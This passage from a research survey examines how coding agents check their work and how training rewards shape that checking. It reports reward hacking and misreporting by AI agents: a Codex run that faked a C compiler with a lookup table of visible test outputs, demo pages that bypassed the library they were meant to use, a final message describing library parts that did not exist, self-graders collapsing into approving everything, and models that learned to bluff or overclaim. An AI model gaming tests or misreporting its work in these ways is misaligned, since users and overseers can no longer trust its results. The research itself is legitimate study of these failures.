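- The verifier writes and freezes its first tests before it sees the code.
- The verifier reports defects but doesn't repair them, since it would then have work of its own to defend.
- The final report lists what nobody has verified.

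Before any of this, a person approves a *verification contract*, which lists the claims the verifier must demonstrate and the evidence each one needs. For a document service, one claim might be that no user's request ever returns another user's document. Once the verifier has frozen its first tests, it may read the code and add more tests, for example to catch mutants the first ones missed.

Sion and April tested part of this procedure in a study whose main hypotheses they registered in advance. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small Python services, five times each, from detailed specifications. The researchers then ran the builder's and the verifiers' tests on versions of the services with 46 planted faults. All verifiers in the table worked in a fresh context.

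| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults detected | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% | none |
| Same model, specification only | 90.6% | 67,000 |
| Same model, specification and code together | 93.7% | 76,000 |
| Same model, specification first, then code | 95.4% | 126,000 |
| GPT-5.5, specification first, then code | 85.1% | 70,000 |

The full procedure with the same model detected 11 of the 46 faults more often than the builder's tests did, one less often, and the other 34 equally often. Most of the gains came from subtle interactions that the builder had programmed correctly but never tested. For instance, the payment service gives each payment a key so that a retry doesn't charge the customer twice. The key should belong to the user, but a planted fault tied it to the login session. The builder's tests never caught this fault or a similar one in the same service, while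 the fresh verifier caught them six times out of ten.

This is good evidence that a fresh verifier notices gaps in the builder's tests, but not evidence about shared misreadings, because all 15 of the builder's programs were correct and so contained no misreading for its tests to share. That may also be why seeing the code didn't hurt the verifiers here, unlike in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, where the code was always faulty.

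The verifiers also did work that the builder did not, and some of their advantage may come from that effort rather than from the fresh context. GPT-5.5's poor result is similarly hard to interpret, since it may be a weaker tester and it used about half as many tokens. Sion and April did not test the contract or the final report, because their verifiers worked directly from the specification.

### Working backwards from the repair

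Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework*, try to get independence without a test or a second model. Their method, RETRACE, hides the original bug report and asks the model what problem the repair appears to solve. It works as follows:

1. From the bug report and the agent's trajectory, but not the repair, the model reconstructs the reasoning that led to the intended change.
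2. From the repair and the trajectory, with the bug report removed, the model describes the problem that the repair addresses.
3. The model compares this description with the real bug report and labels the match "same", "partial" or "different".
4. If something doesn't fit, the model works out whether the reasoning or the code needs another look, and the agent revises its work.

For the agent in the shop, the second step would probably produce "the average crashes when prices are stored as text". The owner wrote only that the average sometimes crashes, so this description fits the complaint well enough to pass. The mismatch would be obvious if the owner had reported a crash on days without sales. Li and colleagues acknowledge that vague bug reports weaken the method.

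On the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, RETRACE raised the number of issues solved by GPT-5 mini from 281 to 316 and by MiniMax M2.5 from 379 to 397. Ordinary self-review with a similar budget lowered both counts slightly, to 274 and 370. On a sample of 120 issues in another scaffold, OpenHands, RETRACE raised GPT-5 mini's count from 45 to 68, but self-review raised it to 64, so most of the gain was possible without hiding anything.

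Another test by Li and colleagues suggests that hiding the bug report is probably not the only reason RETRACE helps. On 120 issues in the original scaffold, GPT-5 mini solved 60 without RETRACE and 68 with only the backward step. It also solved 68 with only the forward step, which does see the bug report, and 73 with the full method. Each figure comes from a single run. The results show that RETRACE can improve an agent's work, but they don't show how far a user should trust its approval, because Li and colleagues don't report how often it accepts a wrong repair.

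### What independence costs

The extra computation is the easiest drawback to measure, and it varies a lot. The verifiers in Sion and April's study used tens of thousands more tokens per program. Li and colleagues report no increase in the price per issue, because most of the added input was text that the model provider had already processed and could charge for at a lower rate.

False rejections can be more harmful. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write test suites from a specification alone, then ran the suites on a correct human implementation. The implementation passed only 30% of GPT-5.6's suites and 56% of Claude Fable 5's, with the other two models in between. Fable 5's suites accepted the correct implementation most often, but they caught just 13% of wrong implementations, while GLM-5.2's caught 84%. These detection rates rest on few examples.

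In Sion and April's study, which used precise specifications, only 0.7% to 2.3% of the verifiers' tests were truly wrong. Even so, one wrong test can block a release. If each of 50 tests has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 39%. The tests that the same-model verifier wrote from the specification alone would have blocked 6 of the 15 correct programs.

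That number was 13 before Sion and April corrected a fault in their test-running software. The software called some tests without the arguments they needed, so those tests failed on every program. In one run, the builder identified the cause, reported it in its reply and left its correct code alone. A builder therefore needs a way to dispute a failed check, and someone other than the builder needs to settle the dispute.

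A separate verifier also lacks much of what the builder has learned. This can help because the verifier may ask about something the builder settled without telling anyone. Verifiers that started from the specification alone raised at least one open question in 91% of runs. In the shop, such a verifier might ask what the summary should show on a day without sales. But if the owner has already told the builder to leave it blank, a verifier that never received that message may reject a correct repair. The verifier should get everything the owner said, but not the builder's interpretation of it.

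## What do rewards teach agents about checking, and when do agents game the check?

Developers usually train coding agents with an *outcome reward*, a single reward at the end of each attempt that depends only on whether the hidden tests pass. The agent gets no direct reward for checking its work, so it learns about checking only from how its checks affect the final result.

### What an outcome reward pays for

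For a user, a check is worth making if it is likely enough to reveal a costly error. For an agent trained on an outcome reward, a revealed error is worth nothing until the agent repairs it, and a false alarm can lead the agent to spoil work that was right. Checking therefore pays when

*p* × *d* × *r* × *R* > *c* + *h*

where *p* is still the chance that the work is wrong and *d* the chance that the check reveals the error. The new terms are *r*, the chance that the agent repairs a detected error, *R*, the reward for a correct result, *c*, the cost of the extra steps, and *h*, the expected harm from false alarms.

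In this example with made-up numbers, the agent in the shop earns a reward of 1 for a working repair. Its first repair is wrong 40% of the time, its test detects half of the errors, and it fixes half of those, so the test adds 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10 to the expected reward. The test also wrongly rejects one in ten correct repairs, and the agent spoils three in ten of those, which subtracts 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.018. If the extra steps subtract another 0.02 because the agent sometimes runs out of time, the test's net gain is about 0.06.

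If the agent improves until only 10% of its first repairs are wrong, the same test adds 0.025 and false alarms subtract 0.027. The test then no longer raises the average reward, even with no penalty for the steps. Training would discourage testing unless the tests improved along with the repairs.

A gain of 0.06 is also hard to detect in training. Every step of a passing attempt gets the same credit, including the careless ones, and the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same result. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) calculate in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* that all eight attempts in a group get the same result 43% of the time on a task the agent solves once in ten attempts, and 66% of the time on one it solves once in twenty. A small advantage can still add up over thousands of tasks. But a pass-or-fail reward can't distinguish good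 debugging from poor debugging that ends in the same result, as Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*.

Some developers deliberately discourage extra steps. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) added a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds. By the end of training, the bonus had lowered success on new tasks by 8 percentage points, and agents trained with it often acted on a familiar guess before seeing any evidence for it.

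Other useful behaviour earns no reward. With the first set of numbers, the agent's test reveals errors in 20 of 100 attempts, and the agent repairs 10 of them. In the other 10, it earns zero whether it tells the owner that the program still crashes or claims success. It also earns zero whether it deletes the test or leaves it in the project with an explanation, although leaving it gives the owner something to rerun. If the grader also reads the final message, honesty may lower the reward. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a grader may rate a report that admits partial work below one that claims completeness. It cites OpenAI's view that such graders caused its o3 model to make false claims about its own actions, but does not test whether they did.

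### Checking before and after training

Two groups have compared how agents behave early and late in training with an outcome reward of 1 or 0. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on 2,699 software tasks. *CodeMidas* (2026) describes training Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 on 5,545 software tasks.

| Training run | Measure | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEGO-RL | Files examined before the first edit | 3.5 | 6.9 |
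| LEGO-RL | Trajectories with a failed command that still solve the task | 63.9% | 66.8% |
| LEGO-RL | Trajectories that reread a file after editing it | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| CodeMidas | Distinct checking commands after the last edit | 2.03 | 2.53 |

Agents ran more distinct checking commands, so an outcome reward doesn't necessarily suppress checking. They reread their edits far more often, but rereading gives no outside evidence, and they recovered from failed commands only slightly more often. The agents also did more overall. In Du and colleagues' run, turns per trajectory rose by 78%. In *CodeMidas*, checking commands rose by a quarter, while reading and searching before the first edit rose by almost half.

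On other benchmarks, checking commands increased by a large amount only for terminal tasks, from 2.01 to 2.61. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software issues, they rose from 0.80 to 0.96. *CodeMidas* also compares attempts at the same task by the same version of the model. Attempts in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 points more often, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 6.6. This is only an association, because an attempt that is going well leaves more time for tests. When Chen and colleagues used instructions to change agents' test writing, they found no clear effect on success.

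Mehta and colleagues looked at what the tests examined rather than how many there were. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 expert-written tasks. The reward was the share of the requested behaviour that passed hidden tests, but it dropped to zero if the agent broke anything that had worked before. Partial credit makes it possible to rank attempts during training even when none is fully right.

In one example, an agent had to add default values to two forms of function definition, named and unnamed. The original model handled only the unnamed form, and every test it wrote used that form. The trained model began with the named example in the specification, then tried other variants. In another task, the agent had to write a decompressor with no reference program available. The trained model first wrote a compressor, so it could compress data, decompress it and see whether the original came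 back.

These are good independent checks. The trained model also needed fewer steps than the original, and the median on one benchmark fell from 150 to 98. However, Mehta and colleagues chose the examples from tasks that only the trained model solved, which biases the comparison towards finding better tests after training. They did not count how often such tests occurred or train a second model with a different reward.

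*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports that models trained on verifiable rewards got better at judging their own final answers but could get worse at judging the full reasoning behind an answer.

### When the tests behind the reward are wrong

Correct work often doesn't earn the reward, contrary to what the incentive model assumes. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a widely used collection of training tasks taken from GitHub. Its hidden tests come from the developers who fixed each issue, and builders of such collections normally confirm only that the original code fails the tests and the reference repair passes them.

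Claude and GPT models checked every test assertion against the issue. When a model flagged an assertion as too strict, it wrote a different repair that followed the issue, and Zhang and colleagues counted an error only if the tests rejected that repair. They found such errors in 55% of 2,001 tasks. In their training sample, 74% of the tasks that a small Qwen model never solved had a test that rejects correct repairs, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. Many tasks that look too hard may therefore just have faulty tests.

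One task is to add a warning to pandas, a Python library for data analysis, for when programmers use an outdated kind of input. The issue describing the task doesn't include the wording, but the hidden test requires the developers' exact text. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. The two that passed reproduced the developers' sentence, and four others failed only because their wording differed. An agent could test its repair thoroughly against the issue and never discover this requirement, so the reward favours guessing or remembering the sentence over checking. In another task, 30 of 40 attempts made the change described in the issue and earned nothing, while the only rewarded attempt added something that wasn't in the issue.

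The tests also accept incorrect patches. Of 1,854 different patches that passed, at least 26.1% broke something that worked in both the original code and the reference repair. An agent that finds and fixes such damage gets no more reward than one that never checks for it.

To see whether the errors matter, Zhang and colleagues trained the Qwen model on three sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set.

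| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |

Developers often drop tasks that the model never solves. This filter removed 40% of the flawed tasks but only 4% of the flawed-task groups that affected training. The harmful errors were in tasks that some attempts passed for the wrong reason.

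Zhang and colleagues also added tests to the audited set that caught a quarter of the wrong patches. The model barely adapted to them, and its benchmark scores did not change detectably. This doesn't show that false acceptance is harmless, because the new tests covered only 143 tasks and the benchmarks' own tests also accept wrong patches. The audit's verdicts are imperfect too. Two of the researchers both agreed with the models on 33 of 45 suspect assertions. Of 15 patches that the models had labelled wrong, one researcher confirmed only 10 and the other only 12. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether better rewards changed how agents check their work.

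### When the agent can see the tests

Hidden tests at least force an agent to decide for itself what to check, whereas an agent that can see the tests can work directly toward passing them. Du and colleagues saw agents find shortcuts to grading information during training, so they restricted network access and hid the project's history.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives agents open access to some of the tests. Agents build 30 programs, whose reference versions range from about 1,500 lines for a parser to about 110,000 for an operating-system kernel. Each visible test covers one feature, such as sorting or joining database tables. Hidden tests combine the features in ways the specification already requires. The measure is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

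The agents scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but their scores on hidden tests were often far lower. The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap.

In the most blatant case, Codex had to build a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and printed the stored result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the attempts kept the lookup table because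 its visible score was higher. *SpecBench* involves no training, but a reward based on the visible tests would favour the same attempt.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agents built features that worked on their own but failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, but that label seems too broad. The hidden tests are harder, so even an agent that had never seen the visible tests would probably score lower on the hidden ones.

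Their own attempt to close the gap supports this. Adding visible tests that combine features cut the gap for one database from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points for the C compiler. More tests help an agent that could have connected the features but had no reason to, though not much when connecting them is the hard part.

### Building to the test

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) studied a case where the tests were sound but the agents still did not deliver what was asked for. They used GitHub's Copilot CLI, a commercial coding agent, with either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The agent received a working data table written in React, a framework for web pages, and had to rebuild it in Angular, another framework, as a library that other programmers could reuse.

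A library can't be clicked on, so someone has to build a small demo page that uses it. The researchers' 222 tests operate such a page in a browser and compare its behaviour with the original's. They check only for behaviour that the original has, and the agent could see just each test's name and whether it passed.

Each model was run three times in each of three conditions. In the first, the agent had no access to the tests and was prompted to verify its work against the original. In the second, it could run the tests, but the prompt described them as "a development aid, not as the goal". The third dropped that warning and some of the advice on how to work. All 18 runs had the same task description, which called for reusable parts rather than a single demo.

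Ma and colleagues then examined four features in each delivery: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and navigating by keyboard. They looked for demos that implemented these features in their own code instead of using the library's.

| Model | Condition | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs where the demo replaced part of the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No tests | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 |
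| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tests with warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tests without warning | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | No tests | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Tests with warning | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Tests without warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

Without the tests, the agents delivered real libraries that lacked 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours. With the tests, 11 of 12 runs scored 221 or 222, and the other, a GPT-5.5 run, never ran the tests and built an ordinary, incomplete library. But in 7 of the 12 runs, the demo implemented at least one feature itself instead of using the library. Across those runs, the library lacked the feature in eight cases, and in twelve it had a version that the demo never used. One GPT-5.5 run delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, though its final message described the parts of one.

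To confirm that the twelve versions were unused, the researchers ran an *ablation*, which means disabling a part to see what depends on it. They replaced the library's code for a feature with code that does nothing, then reran the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed, so the demo can't have been using the library. The same change to a Claude run with a properly connected library broke 12 of the 29. Disabling each of the twelve unused versions left the test results unchanged, while disabling each of three connected features for comparison changed them.

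The tests also seem to have displaced the agents' own checks. Claude wrote 10 or 11 files of unit tests in each of the three runs without the tests, and none in the six runs with them. Those unit tests were not good enough, though, because they checked pieces of code and never operated the table in a browser. In one run, Claude considered a browser test but decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic". That run failed 33 of the 222 tests.

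Ma and colleagues call the missing habit *validation self-awareness*. An agent has it if it chooses a check that suits what it is delivering and runs that check without being asked. For a library, this would mean using it from another program, as a customer would. They found the habit in none of the 18 runs. But the first condition told the agent to verify its work, so it is better evidence about which checks agents choose than about whether they check unprompted.

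The study observes two deployed agents on one task, and it doesn't show that training caused the behaviour. Ma and colleagues leave open whether it comes from training on test-based rewards or from something else. Three runs in each condition are also too few to show how much the warning helped.

### When the model grades itself

Many tasks have no tests, so some developers let a model score the attempts. If the same model writes and grades the answers, training can raise the reward by making the grading more lenient.

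*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with Command R7B, a small model from the company Cohere, on instructions with several requirements, such as three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel". Another model first turned each instruction into a checklist. Command R7B then wrote answers and judged them against each item, and the reward was based on the share of items it approved. Training updated the writer and the grader together, so nothing kept the grading standard fixed. On IFEval, a benchmark that grades such answers by fixed rules, the score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 training steps. The researchers call this *always-yes collapse* because the grader ends up approving almost everything.

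As a remedy, they also train the model to grade examples with known labels, and recent answers on which its repeated votes clearly lean one way. They take several votes on each item and penalise "yes" votes on answers that failed the checklist as a whole. With all of these measures and eight votes per item, the score reached 77.0% after 100 steps. That run was much shorter than the one that collapsed, so it doesn't show that the remedy would hold for 400 steps.

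Separate graders did much better. Two larger models, each kept fixed during training, raised the score to 84.2% and 85.0% after 500 steps. When a fixed copy of the original Command R7B did the grading, the score was 73.8% after 200 steps, about where it began. Keeping the grader fixed seems to have prevented the collapse, but the model did not improve with a grader no better than itself. These results cover only single written answers, and an agent that can also run code has other evidence to grade by.

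Wu and colleagues limit the damage in another way. Their software agents also judge their own attempts, but compare only attempts at the same task with the same test result, and the bonus is too small for lenient grading to lift a failed attempt above one that passed. Two Qwen models improved with this method, though the agent could still learn to favour attempts that merely look careful.

### Experiments that vary the reward

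Finding out what a reward teaches requires changing the reward while keeping the rest of the training the same. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) comes close by changing what models believe about the reward. The researchers took versions of a model in OpenAI's o3 line from early and late in its reinforcement learning. They trained some copies of each to believe that the grader rewards finished tasks while the company's leadership demands honesty, and other copies to believe the reverse. On two tasks that tempt a model to lie about its results, the early version was about as honest under either belief, while the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward.

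Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, varied the reward. They showed small models a Python function and asked whether it was right. The model could answer "correct", which earned a fixed reward and was not checked. Or it could answer "buggy" and give an input meant to make the function fail, which earned a reward only if the input exposed a fault. On a buggy function, a model could therefore guarantee itself a reward by falsely answering "correct", but risked earning nothing if it looked for the fault.

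Their basic prediction is that the honest answer survives training if

success rate × pay for a valid input > pay for "correct".

Before training, one model found a valid input in 73.5% of its attempts, so the reward for a valid input had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for "correct". Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on two code models, on logic puzzles and on school mathematics, where the safe answer was "I don't know". They counted a run as collapsed if it ended with honest answers in at most 20% of cases, and no run above the threshold collapsed. They located the threshold only roughly on the code tasks, where models collapsed when the reward for the honest answer was on average 0.95 times the reward for the bluff, and stayed honest when it was twice as large.

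They also replaced the check with a lottery that rewarded the honest answer at random, at the same average rate as at the start. In nine matched pairs of runs on the logic puzzles, all slightly or well below the threshold, honesty collapsed in every lottery run but survived in five of the runs with a real check, with two more undecided. The real check rewarded only valid evidence, so the models got better at producing it, sometimes quickly enough for honesty to earn the higher reward. When honesty collapsed on the simpler puzzles, the model stopped reporting the difference between true and false cases, but a classifier reading its internal activity could still separate most of them.

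Larger rewards for evidence of faults did not always help. When the honest answer earned three times as much reward as the bluff on average, the two code models found most bugs but recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs, compared with 80% and 74% before training. Training on buggy programs alone was worse. One model learned to report bugs, and within 30 steps it called every correct program buggy.

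These models had at most 3.8 billion parameters and gave one answer at a time, with no long task to finish. Each code result comes from a single run. The experiment also rewards the evidence directly, which an ordinary outcome reward does not. But it isolates the effect of the reward and shows that rewarding a model for finding faults also requires including correct work in the training set and penalizing the model for rejecting it.

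## How can training reward checks that catch errors?

Developers can reward an agent's tests directly instead of relying on an outcome reward to improve them indirectly. The simplest reward is 1 if correct code passes the agent's test and 0 if it doesn't. This would discourage incorrect tests, such as one that expects the average of 2, 4 and 6 to be 5. But the safest way to earn the reward is to write a test that checks very little. For example, a test that confirms only that `average([2, 4, 6])` returns a value would earn the full reward, even though almost any version of the function would pass it.

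*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) points out that a useful test must also reject plausible wrong solutions. The rewards below differ mainly in how they combine the two requirements and where the wrong solutions come from.

### Counting the wrong programs that a test rejects

An early method, called CURE, comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*. One model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for the same exercise, and the researchers run every program on every test. Trusted tests that came with the exercise determine which programs are right. In simplified notation, each of the model's own tests then earns

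*R* = *vW* − *w*

where *W* is the number of wrong programs, *w* is the number of wrong programs that pass the test, and *v* is 1 if every right program passes and 0 otherwise. So a test that accepts all the right programs earns one point for each wrong program it rejects. A test that fails even one right program loses a point for each wrong program it accepts.

Suppose 10 of the 16 programs are right and 6 are wrong.

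| Test | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Simple reward | CURE reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only that a value comes back | 10 | 6 | 1 | 6 − 6 = 0 |
| Checks the empty list correctly | 10 | 2 | 1 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Expects the wrong value for an empty list | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Rejects every program | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Unlike the simple reward, CURE's reward distinguishes the useful test from the empty one, but it gives 0 both to a test that accepts everything and to one that rejects everything. Training compares tests for the same exercise, so it discourages such tests only when the model also writes a better one.

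Wang and colleagues derived the reward from a way of choosing between programs, which is to pick the one that passes the most tests. If *p* is the share of tests that are correct, *a* the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and *b* the chance that it passes an incorrect one, then a right program gains an average lead per test of

μ = *p*(1 − *a*) − (1 − *p*)*b*

For example, if 80% of the tests are correct, *a* is 40% and *b* is 10%, then μ is 0.48 − 0.02 = 0.46. With *m* tests, the probability that a right program outscores a wrong one is at least about 1 − e^(−μ²*m*/8). This bound is loose, giving only about 34% for 16 tests and 93% for 100. It also assumes that the tests err independently, which is optimistic when one author writes all the tests.

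With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, training with CURE's reward produced stricter tests than training with the simple reward. Wrong programs still passed 36.5% of the correct tests, compared with 42.2% under the simple reward, and 9.1% of the incorrect tests, compared with 14.7%. Across two model sizes and five sets of exercises, CURE raised the share of tests that were correct by an average of 37.8 percentage points, and the share of programs that were correct by 5.3.

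CURE scores programs only on the trusted tests. If the model's own tests also counted, it could raise its programs' scores by writing easy tests. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training two models with opposite rewards. The coder is rewarded more when its programs pass and the tester when they fail, so the tester can safely read each program to look for weak points. Half of the tester's reward depends on whether its tests are valid. When the whole reward depended on validity, the tester settled on trivial tests. When none of it did, a combined score for correct and fault-revealing tests fell from 7.14 to 3.94. *ATGen* (2025) also uses an opponent, but its opponent is a code generator that looks for programs that pass the tester's current test and fail a trusted set of tests.

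### Making wrong programs on purpose

A model's own mistakes may be too few or too obvious to train a good tester. Mutants are easier to produce in quantity, and a reward can count how many a test catches. But a plain count encourages long lists of tests that all catch the same faults. *MIST-RL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when an existing test-writing model was asked for 20 tests per exercise, the first five accounted for more than 85% of what the whole set achieved. About 60% of the later assertions covered parts of the code whose mutants earlier tests had already caught.

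Zhu and colleagues therefore train the model to write one test at a time and reward each test only for catching mutants that earlier tests missed. They penalize a test that catches nothing new, and the penalty grows as the list of tests gets longer.

Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026), in *Ockhamareto*, reward a complete set of tests with

0.2 × (share of tests that correct code passes) + 0.8 × (share of mutants caught)

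and add a bonus for short sets, but only if no other attempt at the task is at least as good with no more tests and better on one of the two counts. They also assign credit within the set. In their example, three tests are the first to catch 40, 2 and 0 of 100 mutants. The average is 14, so training reinforces the text of the test that caught 40 and discourages the text of the other two. They give no reward for the share of code that the tests run, because a model could raise it with assertions that a result "is not None".

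On a benchmark of Python functions, Ockhamareto caught 49.9% of mutants with an average of 2.6 tests. Huang and colleagues' own version of MIST-RL, trained from the same Qwen model, caught 31.3% with 4.7 tests. But a larger share of Ockhamareto's tests were incorrect. Correct code passed 68.8% of them, compared with 72.7% of MIST-RL's. On code from larger projects, the figures were 57.6% and 85.0%.

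In both studies, the model sees the correct code while it writes the tests, so it can work out the expected values from it. Such tests are useful for catching later changes that break working software. An agent that has just attempted a repair can't rely on its code in this way, because the code may be wrong.

### Rewarding an agent for its repair and its test

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, apply mutation to this harder case. They trained Qwen3-Coder-30B on 230 issues from SWE-bench Verified and kept the other 270 for evaluation. The agent first learned from recorded attempts, then went through reinforcement learning as follows:

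1. The agent makes six separate attempts at an issue. In each, it writes a repair and a test with one or more assertions.
2. Fixed rules and a separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, turn each repair into faulty variants, for example by shifting a boundary or changing a value.
3. The agent sees which variants its test missed. It can revise the repair or the test up to three times, with a penalty for extra rounds.
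4. The official tests judge the variants and the agent's other five repairs for the same issue. Those that fail become the set of known wrong repairs. Those that pass don't count, since a good test should perhaps accept them.
5. The researchers' software runs the agent's test on each known wrong repair and records which assertions fail.

The agent never sees the official tests or their verdicts. The reward for an attempt is

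*R* = 3.0 × *correct* + 1.0 × *check* + 0.4 × *edit* + 0.2 × *process*

The *correct* term is 1 if the repair passes the official tests and 0 otherwise. The *edit* and *process* terms each range from 0 to 1. *Edit* rewards plausible edit locations and variety between attempts, and *process* rewards reproducing the bug before editing. Both count only if *correct* is 1 or the *check* term is positive.

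The *check* term is the share of known wrong repairs that the test catches, plus 0.5 if it catches all of them, minus a penalty for misjudging the agent's own repair. The penalty is 0.5 for accepting a wrong repair and 0.25 for rejecting a right one.

Suppose there are ten known wrong repairs, and each attempt below has an *edit* score of 0.5 and a *process* score of 1.

| Attempt | Calculation | Reward |
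|---|---|---|
| Right repair; the test accepts it and catches 8 of 10 | 3 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 | 4.2 |
| Wrong repair; the test accepts it and catches 4 of 10 | 0 + (0.4 − 0.5) | −0.1 |
| Wrong repair; the test rejects it and catches 4 of 10 | 0 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 | 0.8 |

An ordinary outcome reward would give zero to both wrong repairs. Here, the agent earns more if its test exposes its mistake. But a wrong repair can't outscore a correct one, even with an excellent test, because the other terms combined can't outweigh the reward for correctness.

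Mohsin and colleagues also assign credit to individual assertions. Each variant that the test catches is worth one unit, adjusted for the kind of fault, and the assertions that caught it share the unit equally. Suppose an assertion about the empty list catches three variants, and another about the average of 2, 4 and 6 catches only one of the same three. Ignoring the adjustment, the first gets 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 units, or 83% of the credit, and the second gets 0.5, or 17%. Training then gives extra weight to the text of the assertions in proportion to their shares. It does this only in attempts that scored above the group's average and in which either the repair was right or the test caught every known wrong repair.

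### What each part of the reward changes

To separate the effects, Mohsin and colleagues trained several versions from one starting checkpoint, using the same issues and amount of training. The third column shows how often repairs accepted by the agent's test were correct.

| Reward | Issues solved at the first attempt | Accepted repairs that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 35.2% | 26.8% |
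| Correct repairs only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| Correct repairs and the *check* term | 40.7% | 38.4% |
| The same, plus credit per assertion | 43.0% | 41.7% |

Rewarding only correct repairs made the agent better at repairs but barely made its tests' approval more reliable. Most of the gain in reliability came from rewarding the tests themselves. Rewarding correct repairs had a larger effect on how often the tests rejected wrong repairs. On a fixed collection of repairs, the tests rejected 73% of the wrong ones before reinforcement learning, 78% after training that rewarded only correct repairs, and 87.4% after training with the full reward.

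The published rates imply that only about one repair in nine was right before the agent's test screened them, so fewer than half of the accepted repairs were right even at the end. Acceptance by the test multiplied the odds that a repair was right by about 2.7 before reinforcement learning and by about 6.3 afterwards.

The evidence about repairs is weaker. The agent trained with the full reward solved only about nine more of the 270 issues than the agent trained with the outcome reward, and part of that difference could be chance. A separate experiment gives some support for a real benefit. When Mohsin and colleagues kept the original agent's repairs and used the trained agent's tests to decide which repair to submit, the solve rate rose from 31.9% to 36.5%.

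Before training, the median test had no assertions, much like the scripts full of printed values that Chen and colleagues found. After training, it had 11 assertions and was shorter, at 33 lines instead of 42.

The improvement carried over to other code, though unevenly. On issues from projects excluded from the training set, reinforcement learning raised the solve rate by 7.8 percentage points, about as much as on issues from projects in the training set. It raised the solve rate from 24.2% to 31.8% on SWE-PolyBench, another collection of software issues, and from 15.7% to 20.2% on SWE-bench Pro, where the share of accepted repairs that were right rose only from 21.0% to 24.7%. The agent solved none of the 113 tasks in a harder collection, DeepSWE, before or after training. The researchers had used all 500 SWE-bench Verified issues to diagnose the original agent's weaknesses, so the 270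 evaluation issues influenced the method's design even though the agent never trained on them.

### Training a separate test agent

Mohsin's agent writes the repair and the test, so one misreading can still affect both. In ExecCritic, Tao and colleagues divide the work between two agents, both based on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, and train each with its own reward.

The test agent sees the issue and the old code but no repair. It has up to five tries to submit a test that fails cleanly on the old code. The software then freezes that test and runs it on the other agent's repair. If the repair fails, the repair agent sees the output, but not the test's source, and can revise its repair up to five times. If it thinks the test is wrong, it may submit a repair that fails. If the test agent never produces a test that fails on the old code, the first repair stands.

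During training, the researchers also run each test on the reference repair and on up to eight other repairs that the official tests have already judged. They then calculate the test's *balanced accuracy*, the average of the rates at which it accepts correct repairs and rejects wrong ones. The reward rises in steps with this average.

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No valid test submitted | −0.2 |
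| The test passes the old code or fails the reference repair | 0 |
| It judges both correctly, with balanced accuracy below 80% | 0.2 |
| It judges both correctly, with balanced accuracy from 80% to just under 100% | 0.5 |
| It judges both correctly, with balanced accuracy of 100% | 1.0 |

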